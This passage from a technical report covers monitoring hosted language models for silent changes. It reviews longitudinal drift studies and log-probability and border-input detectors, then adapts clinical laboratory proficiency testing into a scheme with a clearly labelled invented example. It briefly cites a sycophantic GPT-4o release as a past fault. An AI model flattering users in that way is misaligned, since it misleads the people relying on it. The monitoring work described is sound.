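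*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs* makes the same point about factories. An alarm on a chart does not identify its cause, so staff should contain the problem and gather evidence before they adjust anything. A company that rewrites its system prompt as soon as measured refusals rise may be reacting to a judge that has become stricter. It would then have changed the prompt unnecessarily and would still need to correct the judge.

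Once a company has traced the shift to the hosted model, it needs to find out which responses the shift affected. It can review its logged responses in batches, working backwards as laboratories do with patients' samples, even if the old version of the model is gone.

A review that goes back only to the last run that passed may miss the start of the change. In the refusal example, a run after the change still passes 70% of the time, so the change could easily have begun several days before the alarm. The chance of nine such runs passing in a row is about 4%, so a review that goes back nine runs before the alarm would usually reach the start. A CUSUM chart gives a more direct estimate, because the change probably began soon after the last run at which the running total was zero.

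The user then has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. They can, for example, keep the model, move to another version or provider, or add instructions that compensate for the shift.

The user should set a new baseline only after that decision. It needs fresh runs, because the results that caused the alarm are likely to be more extreme than the model's new average. The review on manufacturing recommends giving each baseline a version number and recording which version every monitoring rule uses. For a hosted model, the record should also include the date, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. Without this record, a later user could mistake a baseline set as a temporary compromise for the model's normal behaviour.

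## What long-term monitoring of live services has found

Several groups have looked for changes in hosted models by sending the same prompts to live services at regular intervals, over periods of three weeks to eight months. The study that first drew wide attention to the problem compared only two dates.

### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse and saw the drop as proof.

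The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The original test had therefore detected a change in the model's habitual answer, which is little evidence about its ability.

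The revised paper, the source of the 84% and 51%, uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Its results for GPT-4 break down like this:

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June row fits the objection. The March version seems to have had some real ability, since it recognised 70% of the composites, but many of these were easy. About two-thirds of the composites in the range tested are even or end in 5, and a model that called only those numbers composite would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with factors below 30, which may be why they saw no ability.

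Even if the objection is right, GPT-4's behaviour changed, and some of the other changes were large. Between the March and June versions, the share of survey questions on which it gave an opinion fell from 98% to 23%, and the share of programs that ran exactly as the model returned them fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the second drop to extra text that the June version put around the code, so the code itself may have been no worse, but a product that ran the output directly would still have broken.

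OpenAI offered the two versions under different names, so none of this was a silent change. A customer who had pinned the March version would have kept it. People still cite the prime-number result as a loss of accuracy. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about reviews of mental health research, cites it without mentioning the objection. The letter's main point, that studies of "GPT-4" may have tested several different systems, holds without that result.

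### How often endpoints change

The survey that Chauvin and colleagues began in mid-2025 came much closer to measuring silent changes. They checked log probabilities hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints. The tracking time in the table is the total across all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Tracking time (years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
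|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Each endpoint had one suspected change every 14 months on average. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, partly because most of the endpoints served them. They also appear to have changed more often than closed models, although their users might expect them to be the most stable. If every OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoint served a closed model, the rates were roughly 1.1 suspected changes a year per endpoint for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones.

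OpenAI's endpoints had no changes, which is probably not just luck, since about six would be expected at the overall rate. Still, a true rate as high as 0.43 changes a year would produce none in 6.9 years about 5% of the time. The host matters as well as the developer, since one of Azure's changes affected OpenAI's GPT-4o.

All these figures depend on a very strict alarm rule. Each hour, the software compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, using the average absolute difference in log probability. It raised an alarm only if this difference was at least 12 SDs above its own recent mean and also above 1.0. Chauvin and colleagues set the threshold this high because they had no independent record of when the models changed. A limit 3 SDs above the mean would also have given around 500 false alarms across their roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, even if the readings followed a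 normal distribution.

The strict rule misses many changes. A difference of 1.0 means that the listed tokens became more or less likely by a factor of 2.7 on average. In the laboratory, the method can detect a single step of training, but the survey did not use that sensitivity.

The rule is also poor at detecting slow or brief changes. If the log probabilities drifted by 1.0 over a month, consecutive days would differ by about 0.03. A six-hour fault would affect only a quarter of a 24-hour window, so it would need to be four times as large as a lasting one to be detected. The 37 are therefore best read as a count of large, sudden changes. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM charts, which would help detect slow changes.

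Some of the 37 cases may not have mattered to anyone. In one case at Chutes, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Two others appeared on both the free and paid endpoints of the same model.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

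The same group later tried B3IT on live services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports a search of 131 endpoints for border inputs, the prompts whose most likely outputs are nearly tied, which the method depends on. With 2,000 candidate prompts and no paid reasoning tokens, the search succeeded on 76% of the endpoints. The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier list and lasted 23 days.

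Once a day, the researchers collected three answers to each of up to five border inputs. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least another four. This rule excludes brief faults and any change in the first or last few days. Eight endpoints met the condition.

Eight changes in 23 days equals 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability survey. The comparison is rough, because B3IT has a different threshold and the researchers had chosen mostly cheap endpoints, but the higher rate is consistent with the earlier survey having missed many changes.

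One of the eight has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. The company had announced this in its changelog, but a customer who did not read it would have kept using the old name. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that monitoring of many APIs continues and that a website with live results is in preparation.

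### The same model from different providers

Stability Monitor compares whole sets of short responses. Leshin and colleagues tested it by making five changes to a model on their own server while the monitor ran every hour. It detected four at the next run: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, and weights stored at 8 bits instead of 16. The fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 runs to detect. Each change caused exactly one alarm.

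This is a better result for 8-bit weights than either test achieved in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, although Stability Monitor sends 800 requests per run and those tests used 100 prompts. The results describe individual changes and don't include an error detection probability for smaller changes or a false alarm rate over months of stable operation.

Leshin and colleagues compared providers of one open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, over two days in November 2025. Each provider's responses were more similar to one another than to any other provider's. The differences were consistent enough to identify the provider from its responses.

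Stability also varied widely. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, had no changes in November, while almost every run on DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra's requests probably reached servers with different hardware or settings, so that consecutive runs sampled different mixtures of them, since the company is unlikely to have changed the model every few hours. Because Stability Monitor adopts the latest run as its new baseline after each alarm, an endpoint that alternates between two states can trigger alarms repeatedly. The number of alarms then reflects how inconsistent the endpoint is, and is a poor measure of how often anyone altered it.

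DeepInfra had passed every test in Gao and colleagues' 2024 survey of Llama endpoints, so a provider's record with one model may not carry over to another.

In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another provider. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had moved the model to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The planted-change experiments had left open whether a change of hardware can set off an identity test on a live service, and this case is evidence that it can. It is unknown whether the move affected any behaviour that users care about.

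### Ten weeks of human ratings

Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, measured quality directly. Each week for ten weeks, Wiese sent 240 fixed prompts to three services, with 40 prompts in each of six areas, including factual questions, code and safety. Three people scored the responses for correctness from 0 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. Wiese registered the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a result that arose by chance.

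One service stayed stable, one improved steadily, and the third's scores dropped around week 6. In week 7 they were 0.85 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.02), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Stricter rating is also unlikely, because the same people scored the other two services and those scores did not drop. The article does not name the services, so it is hard to compare the drop with a provider's changelog.

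The safety results are much weaker. For the service that improved, Wiese reports that refusals fell from 12% in week 4 to 6% in week 10. With 40 safety prompts and one response to each, the closest possible counts are five refusals in week 4 and two or three in week 10. Even for a fall from five to two, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.43, so a difference that large would be common even if nothing had changed.

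The prompts were the same each week, so a paired comparison is fairer. In the case most favourable to finding a change, three prompts switched from refusal to answer and none switched the other way. The p-value is then 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. Distinguishing 12% from 6% with 90% probability would take about 480 independent responses in each week.

The table includes rates of 6% and 1%, which are impossible with 40 responses because rates can only move in steps of 2.5 points. Wiese may have used a different denominator for them. The unsafe-output rate counts only responses that an automatic rater considers toxic, so politely worded instructions for something dangerous would not be counted.

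For the service whose correctness dropped, refusals rose from 5% to 6% and unsafe outputs from 1% to 3%, then both returned to their earlier levels. Wiese concludes that safety "co-varied" with drift, but differences this small amount to about one response. The study is good evidence that a service's correctness can fall for several weeks, but it cannot show that safety changed too.

### Changes in chat apps and political answers

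In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) monitored consumer chat apps, in which users cannot choose the exact version or see the system prompt. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five configurations of Mistral, Gemini and Claude to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms. Each score came with a confidence rating and a short comment. Vasilyev identified three changes, none of which was obvious in the apps.

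The clearest change was at Mistral on 27 September. Comments on the presidents' actions grew from about 31 characters to 90, and average confidence in those scores fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. For five of the eight quantities Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the change did not overlap the range before it. According to its release notes, Mistral began gradually moving accounts to a new system on 14 September. The visible sign in the app on 27 September was a new name for the private chat mode.

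Claude Sonnet 5 changed more briefly. On six days between 18 and 24 September, it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev calculated very small p-values by comparing these days with every other possible choice of six days. This method treats the days as interchangeable, but neighbouring days may resemble each other. A test that kept the days in order could not give a p-value below about 4%, because the seven-day stretch could have begun on only 24 days of the month. Better evidence is that on 22 September, in the middle of the stretch, Sonnet again gave January as its cutoff and its answers returned to normal.

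Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share of zero scores, normally at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and the cause is unknown. Vasilyev had already seen the results when choosing these five days, so the formal test compares all days before the release with all days after it. Most of the differences remained significant in that test.

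The study also shows how a baseline can be too narrow. Vasilyev shuffled the items each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. Scores differed more between consecutive days than between runs on the same day, probably because the order had changed. The baseline for a shuffled control panel should therefore include many different orders.

Political questions are popular for this kind of monitoring, but current events can change the answers even if the model stays the same. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, therefore separated questions that election news could affect from those it should not affect. They sent over 12,000 questions to 12 models nearly every day from July to November 2024. They found gradual drift and sudden steps, usually mild but persistent across questions. Announced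 updates explained some of these changes, and the others have no known cause.

*Changing Tunes* (2026) tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with 200 political questions a week for 36 weeks. It found a small shift to the right and more hedging over time. The shift to the right often came with the release of a new version, so much of this drift was not silent.

A pinned version should rule out that explanation. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate AI agents. Eight runs in May 2026 gave an average effect of 1.18, but eight runs of the same experiment in June all gave exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation".

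That is too confident. The paper's checks covered the protocol and the model name, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the study's own software, such as a step that stopped reading the model's responses correctly. Running a frozen open-weight model through the same software would have helped separate these explanations. The statistical test shows only that the two sets of results differ.

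### Cost and public trackers

Repeated benchmarks can become too expensive to continue. DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, tested five models four times a day with a general-purpose benchmark. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. At that rate, a full year would have cost $365 per model. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 per endpoint with log probabilities at GPT-4.1's prices, and $0.52 with B3IT on the endpoints in its live test, most of which were cheap.

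The cheap methods cannot show whether a model has become worse at anything. Stability Monitor has the same limitation, and running it every four hours would send about 1.75 million requests a year to each endpoint, 200 times as many as hourly log probability tracking. A company that depends on a model could easily afford $365 a year for a benchmark, but that cost is harder to sustain for a volunteer who publishes the results for everyone.

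Some newer trackers earn money. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a public site that tracks 25 models and also sells a service that routes requests to models. The site runs seven coding tasks every four hours, seven times each, and tests reasoning and tool use once a day. It also runs two other prompts every hour to catch sudden collapses. On 8 November 2026, none of its 75 main detectors, one per model for each of the three test suites, showed a fall.

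The methods are sound in several respects. The site keeps the suites separate, grades code by running it, and restarts a detector when the site's own tests change. To detect slow declines, it uses the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart. The test adds up how far each day's median score falls below the running average, less an allowance of 0.01, and raises an alarm when the total climbs far enough above its lowest point (0.30 for coding and reasoning).

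The moving average is a weakness because it includes the new, lower scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and have no noise. With a fixed average, a lasting fall of 0.05 would trigger an alarm after 8 days. With a moving average, if the fall begins after the minimum ten days of history, the alarm takes 16 days, and a fall of 0.04 never triggers one. With two months of history, a fall of 0.05 triggers an alarm after about 9 days. New models therefore get the weakest protection, and the absence of alarms does not rule out moderate declines.

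The site reports that the hourly check detected all 22 simulated score drops from 100 to 50, typically within four hours, though drops that large should be easy to detect. The alarms also respond only to lower scores, so they would miss a change that made a model more flattering without affecting the code it writes.

### The missing ground truth

The studies use such different definitions of a change that their counts cannot be combined into one rate.

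| Monitoring | Coverage | What counted as a change | Number found | Matched by a provider's published notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability survey | 189 endpoints, over four months | Large jump in first-token probabilities | 37 | None reported |
| B3IT | 53 endpoints, 23 days | Different answers to border inputs for at least four days | 8 | 1 |
| Wiese | 3 services, ten weeks | Step in human correctness scores | 1 | None reported |
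| Vasilyev | 5 chatbot configurations, 30 days | Unusual scores or comments over several days | 3 | 1 |

Providers' notes match two of these 49 suspected changes, and both were public anyway. Parasail's hardware change is the only one in these studies that a provider confirmed after an outsider detected it. The others may well be real, since the thresholds were mostly strict, but nobody can calculate what share are false alarms.

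Missed changes are even harder to count. The log probability survey was running during the Claude bugs of August and September 2025, which Anthropic later dated precisely. Those bugs would have been an ideal test, but none of the 189 endpoints it monitored was Anthropic's. None of these studies reports how its detector performed on a documented fault of that kind.

A study that finds no change should state how small a change it could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier drift studies it reviews do not report this. The closest figures it found were in the 2023 comparison of GPT versions, where the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats.

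Providers could supply much of the missing information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose. Eight keep a public changelog, but these record launches more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only two publish which version each alias currently points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model they access is the one described in its safety evaluation.

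Whether customers can check that a deployed model is unchanged depends more on the provider's choice than on technical limits, at least for open-weight models. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm that it is the same one as before.

Six of the nine developers also have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products. A public tracker may therefore depend on the companies it monitors tolerating it.

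Outsiders can still create some ground truth. They can monitor an alias through an announced switch to see whether the detector catches a known change. Running the same checks on a frozen model on their own hardware shows how often the detector gives false alarms. They also need to start before anything goes wrong, because researchers usually cannot recover what a chatbot would have answered a month ago, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes in its call for daily or weekly monitoring of chatbots' political answers.

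## Proficiency testing across users and providers

In most of the monitoring described so far, a single organisation sent the prompts, so the results could not be used to compare what customers in different regions, or with different resellers, receive. Laboratories make this kind of comparison routinely. As of January 2020, nearly 36,000 US laboratories had to enrol in an approved proficiency testing programme, according to *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency which oversees the laboratories.

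### One round of a glucose scheme

The organiser prepares identical samples, keeps their values secret and sends a set to every laboratory. *Laboratory Requirements*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), specifies material of human origin where possible. For routine chemistry, it sets a minimum of five samples per round and three rounds a year.

Each laboratory measures the samples and reports its results by a deadline. The organiser compares them with the assigned value, its best estimate of what the sample contains, and often calculates a z-score:

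*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and *σ* is a standard deviation (SD) that the organiser sets for the whole scheme. *σ* represents the spread among competent laboratories, so it is usually larger than one laboratory's own SD. ISO 13528 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) gives the usual cut-offs. A z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a reason to investigate, and one of 3 or more calls for corrective action.

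One way to set *σ* is to take a third of the allowable error. For glucose, eCFR allows an error of 8% of the target value or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater. If the target value is 126 mg/dL, the allowable error is 10.1 mg/dL and *σ* is 3.4 mg/dL. Results of 134 and 137 mg/dL then have z-scores of 2.4 and 3.3.

US programmes grade each glucose result only as inside or outside the limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Routine chemistry*, a score below 80% is unsatisfactory, so a laboratory testing five samples can get one wrong and still pass. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance.

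This grading can miss a modest bias. Suppose an analyser reads 5% high with an SD of 2 mg/dL, and all five samples are near 126 mg/dL. Each result has only a 3% chance of falling outside the limit, and the laboratory has less than a 1% chance of failing the round. But its five z-scores would average 1.9, and all or nearly all would be well above zero, which is a clear sign of bias. Laboratories should read their z-scores together, over several rounds if possible.

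Different methods can give different results on the same processed sample because of poor commutability, so organisers often compare a laboratory with a peer group. The eCFR defines a peer group as laboratories with similar instruments, methods or reagents, and does not allow organisers to group them by reagent lot. That makes sense because laboratories that share a bad lot would agree with one another, as happened in Australia when a gentamicin fault gave high results.

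The target value can be the mean of the participants' results after the organiser removes any that lie more than 3 SDs from the original mean. With ten participants, this step can't remove anything, because a result can't lie more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* SDs from a mean that includes it, which is about 2.8 SDs when *n* is 10. The median is safer for small groups because one extreme result hardly moves it.

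For tests with a yes-or-no answer, the organiser needs at least 80% agreement, either among ten or more referee laboratories (ones with a good record in the scheme) or among all participants. If neither group reaches 80%, the organiser can leave the sample ungraded. A prompt that a model refuses half the time would fail this requirement, so a scheme for hosted models should compare refusal rates over many prompts instead of grading single responses.

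After a poor result, the laboratory has to find the cause. Laudus, Nijs and colleagues (2022), in *The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing in Clinical Laboratories*, list the main possible causes: clerical errors, faults in the method or equipment, mistakes by staff, and problems with the test material itself.

### Rules against special treatment

A laboratory knows which vials came from the scheme, so it could take extra care with them. US rules try to prevent this. The main rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the usual staff to test the samples alongside patients' samples, by the usual methods and the usual number of times. The laboratory's director and the person who ran the tests must sign a statement that the laboratory did this. Laboratories must not discuss their results with one another until after the reporting deadline, even if they belong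 to the same company.

The strictest rule forbids a laboratory from sending proficiency testing samples to another laboratory for a test that the first is certified to do itself. A laboratory that does so intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year. The ban applies even if the laboratory would normally send a patient's sample elsewhere for confirmation, although CMS may then impose a lighter penalty for a first offence. A laboratory that receives such a sample must report it.

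ISO/IEC 17043 requires organisers of proficiency tests to have access to statistical expertise, according to ISO. Laudus and colleagues add that it requires trained staff, confidentiality, and procedures for choosing samples and handling complaints. Accreditation under the standard is voluntary and covers individual schemes, so an organiser may run both accredited and unaccredited schemes.

### Whether the schemes reduce errors

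Proficiency testing is good at exposing differences between methods. In one scheme that Laudus and colleagues describe, certified COVID-19 antibody tests gave more correct results than uncertified ones. In others, pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample varied widely. *From COVID-19 tests to free lessons* (Pathology in Practice, 2024), by staff of the British charity UK NEQAS, reports that many laboratories used to look for bilirubin in spinal fluid, a sign of bleeding around the brain, by holding the sample up to the light. The charity's schemes exposed the weakness of this method, and guidelines now address it.

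The evidence that taking part improves laboratories is weaker. Laudus and colleagues, who work for a unit that organises schemes, cite retrospective studies in which regular participants improved. They acknowledge that participants may have become familiar with the scheme, that the schemes changed, and that participating laboratories may differ from others. Rask, Olofsson and colleagues (2025), in *A bottom-up initiated digital external quality assessment scheme*, report that differences between Swedish pathology departments narrowed. This measures agreement more directly, though departments can agree on a wrong answer.

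Laudus and colleagues also say that laboratories do not always treat the samples as routine, although the rules require it. Good scores may therefore reflect a laboratory's most careful work and overstate the quality of its everyday work.

### A scheme for hosted models

In a scheme for hosted models, the organiser would send the same prompts to many users of one model. The users would all run the prompts on the same day and return the responses. The users should cover different regions, types of account and resellers. ISO 13528 would allow this in principle, because ISO says a test item can be a "data set or other information" and a participant can be an individual or organisation.

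Unlike a laboratory, which measures the samples itself, a user would only forward the prompts, so the scheme would test the provider's system. The provider need not know that a round is under way, which removes the main opportunity for special treatment unless the provider recognises the prompts. But the provider has also not agreed to take part and has no duty to investigate a bad result.

Most of the laboratory rules carry over to users with small changes.

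| US rule for laboratories | Rule for users in the scheme |
|---|---|
| Test the samples with the ordinary workload | Send the prompts through the usual account and route, with the settings the organiser specifies |
| Test each sample as often as a patient's | Send each prompt the agreed number of times and return every response |
| Do not discuss results before the deadline | Do not share prompts or responses before the deadline |
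| Do not send samples to another laboratory | Report any reseller or gateway that handles the request |
| Keep records for two years | Keep the raw requests and responses |

The organiser should score all the responses, because if users scored their own with different LLM judges, differences between judges could look like differences between endpoints.

The number of users matters most for faults that affect only some accounts. If a fault affects a share *f* of accounts at random, the chance that at least one of *k* users has it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 8 users, the chance is 57% for a fault that affects 10% of accounts and 8% for one that affects 1%. A 95% chance requires 29 users in the first case and 299 in the second.

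### Two rounds with invented results

In this invented example, eight users send the same 200 prompts to one model in two rounds a week apart. The organiser has set *σ* at 2 percentage points, based on earlier pilot rounds. The assigned value is the median refusal rate, which is 10% in round 1 and 15% in round 2.

| User and route | Round 1 refusals | *z* | Round 2 refusals | *z* | Round 2 *z* using round 1's assigned value |
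|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct, US | 10.0% | 0 | 15.5% | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| B: direct, Germany | 11.5% | 0.75 | 14.0% | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| C: direct, Japan | 9.0% | −0.5 | 16.0% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| D: cloud reseller, US | 10.0% | 0 | 15.0% | 0 | 2.5 |
| E: cloud reseller, Germany | 8.5% | −0.75 | 13.5% | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| F: cloud reseller, Japan | 11.0% | 0.5 | 17.0% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| G: gateway, US | 19.0% | 4.5 | 15.0% | 0 | 2.5 |
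| H: gateway, Germany | 9.5% | −0.25 | 14.5% | −0.25 | 2.25 |

In round 1, only user G deviates. The other seven agree, so the model itself is probably unchanged. H uses the same gateway without trouble, so the fault may lie in the gateway's US service or in G's own setup. The organiser should first check G's raw requests for a wrong temperature, an extra system prompt or a mistyped model name. If these are correct, G and A can swap routes. If A then gets the high refusal rate through the gateway, the gateway is at fault. If G still gets it through the direct service, the cause is in G's account or software.

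In round 2, G's fault has gone and every z-score is between −0.75 and 1, so a report showing only these scores would make the round look normal. The change appears only in the comparison with round 1, where only two of the eight users reach 3. Combining the eight users' results gives much stronger evidence. The median of eight results has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the rise of 5 points is more than four standard errors of the difference between two medians.

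The likely cause is a provider change that reached everyone. A stricter judge would produce the same pattern, so the organiser should rescore the responses from round 1 before announcing anything.

Reusing the prompts makes the comparison between rounds more sensitive, but lets the provider see them twice. Fresh prompts avoid this, but the new set may be easier or harder to answer. Suppose the organiser draws 200 prompts from a large pool in which refusal rates have an SD of 20 points between prompts. The average rate for a draw has an SD of 1.4 points, and the difference between two draws has an SD of 2 points. Adding users does not reduce this variation, because they all receive the same draw. The rise of 5 points would then be only about two standard errors.

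A reasonable compromise is 100 new prompts and 100 repeated from the previous round. With eight users, a 5-point rise measured on the repeated prompts alone would still be about three standard errors.

### Where the assigned value comes from

Aoki, Leão and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing*, describe two sources for the assigned value, a reference laboratory and a consensus. Their example is a Brazilian scheme in which eight laboratories measured the power of the same engine at several speeds. They treated one laboratory as the reference and tested the others for bias against it. ISO generally prefers assigned values that do not depend on the participants' results.

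For an open-weight model, the organiser can be the reference laboratory. It downloads the published weights, runs each prompt perhaps 20 times on its own hardware, and uses the average as the assigned value. This lets it detect an error that all the hosts share. Model Equality Testing used published weights in the same way. The local run can also be wrong, for example if the serving software assembles the prompt incorrectly, so a second team should repeat it with different software.

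For a closed model, only the provider has the weights. The organiser can compare users with one another or with their own past results, but neither comparison can reveal an error that was present for everyone from the start. If a model was already too sycophantic at release, users' results would agree and the baseline would include the fault. A provider could help by publishing its own results on a set of prompts and naming the exact version it tested. Users would have to trust those results, but could check whether the service still matched them.

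A consensus from a few users is also uncertain. The z′-score (pronounced "z-prime") allows for this by adding the standard uncertainty *u* of the assigned value:

*z*′ = (*x* − *X*)/√(*σ*² + *u*²)

When *u* is 0.8 points, user G's score in round 1 falls from 4.5 to 4.2. The correction matters more when the scheme has only three or four users.

### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, runs the closest existing check. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company says that Kimi K2's performance is inconsistent across API vendors and that users had no easy way to check it. Its free verifier focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier replays a fixed set of conversations at the vendor's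 endpoint, then compares when the model calls a tool, and what it writes in the call, with a stored baseline from Moonshot's own API.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its Turbo service made 1,984. The version hosted by Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer than the standard service. Every call from all three was in the correct format, so checking the format alone would have found no difference.

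If each service received the same conversations and answered them independently, the gap between Fireworks and Moonshot's standard service is at least four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model on Fireworks may have been less likely to use tools. But some requests could have failed or hit the output limit, which would lower the count without any change in the model's behaviour.

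vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer investigated a failing deployment of Kimi on vLLM, open-source software that many hosts use to serve models. When a message had no text, vLLM represented it as a list, and Kimi's template for assembling prompts copied the list's raw code into the prompt, which confused the model. The Kimi team updated the template with the engineer's proposed fix. The engineer also found that vLLM read the labels on tool calls too strictly, so it could reject valid calls.

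Part of this fault was in material that Moonshot itself had supplied. A scheme's organiser should therefore be ready to find its own mistakes when a participant fails, just as organisers of laboratory schemes sometimes find that their samples were faulty.

Moonshot has since extended its checks beyond tool calls. Clauday's *Moonshot ships KVV* lists six checks, including the permitted settings, image tasks, long mathematical answers and a coding benchmark.

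These checks have a clear reference and lead to repairs, but they fall short of proficiency testing. Moonshot sells access to the same models as the hosts it evaluates, so it has an interest in the results. Because the baseline comes from its own API, a fault there could make a correct host look wrong. The prompts are public, so a host could tune its service to pass them. The tool doesn't pool results from a host's customers, so it would not reveal that a host serves some of them differently. An independent organiser could fix these problems by keeping the prompts secret, running the published weights itself and recruiting customers of each host.

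### Joint tests by institutes and digital pathology

In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced its first joint testing exercise, led by government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore. They tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The exercise was mainly about the testing methods.

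When several institutes test the same model, differences in their translations, temperatures or scoring methods may explain any disagreement as much as the model's behaviour does. Such joint testing resembles a ring trial, which laboratories often organise among themselves without an outside body. To look for differences between endpoints, the institutes would need to fix the method completely and vary only the account, region or host. They would also need to repeat the exercise regularly to detect drift.

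Pathologists increasingly view scanned slides on a screen, and some proficiency testing schemes send every participant the same digital image. *Digital transformation of pathology*, an expert opinion paper from the European Society of Pathology, points out that such a scheme tests only the screen and the pathologist's interpretation, not how the laboratory prepares and scans the slide. Sending many users the same stored model responses to score would likewise test their judges but not their endpoints.

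UK NEQAS has been designing a scheme that covers scanning too. Each laboratory submits a digital image and the original glass slide for every scanner it uses. Pathology in Practice describes a first trial in February 2024, in which participants used scanners from seven manufacturers and eight file types. The trial software could not open all the files, and converting a file could alter the image that assessors were meant to judge. UK NEQAS also had to consider private data embedded in the files.

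A scheme for hosted models would need similar precautions. Each endpoint should have its own entry, even if one company uses several. Users should return the raw responses, because software that tidies spaces or removes stray characters could erase evidence of a fault. Test prompts should contain no customer data.

### How often to hold a round

Laboratory rounds are too infrequent to catch most silent changes. Results are also slow. *Proficiency Testing Programs for Nonwaived Testing*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows organisers up to 60 days after the deadline to return scores. The table gives the chance that a fault beginning at a random time is active on the day of a round.

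| Fault | Approximate length | Round every four months | Weekly round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's altered instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | 0.5% | 10% |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | 5 days | 4% | 71% |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, 2026 | 15 days | 12% | 100% |

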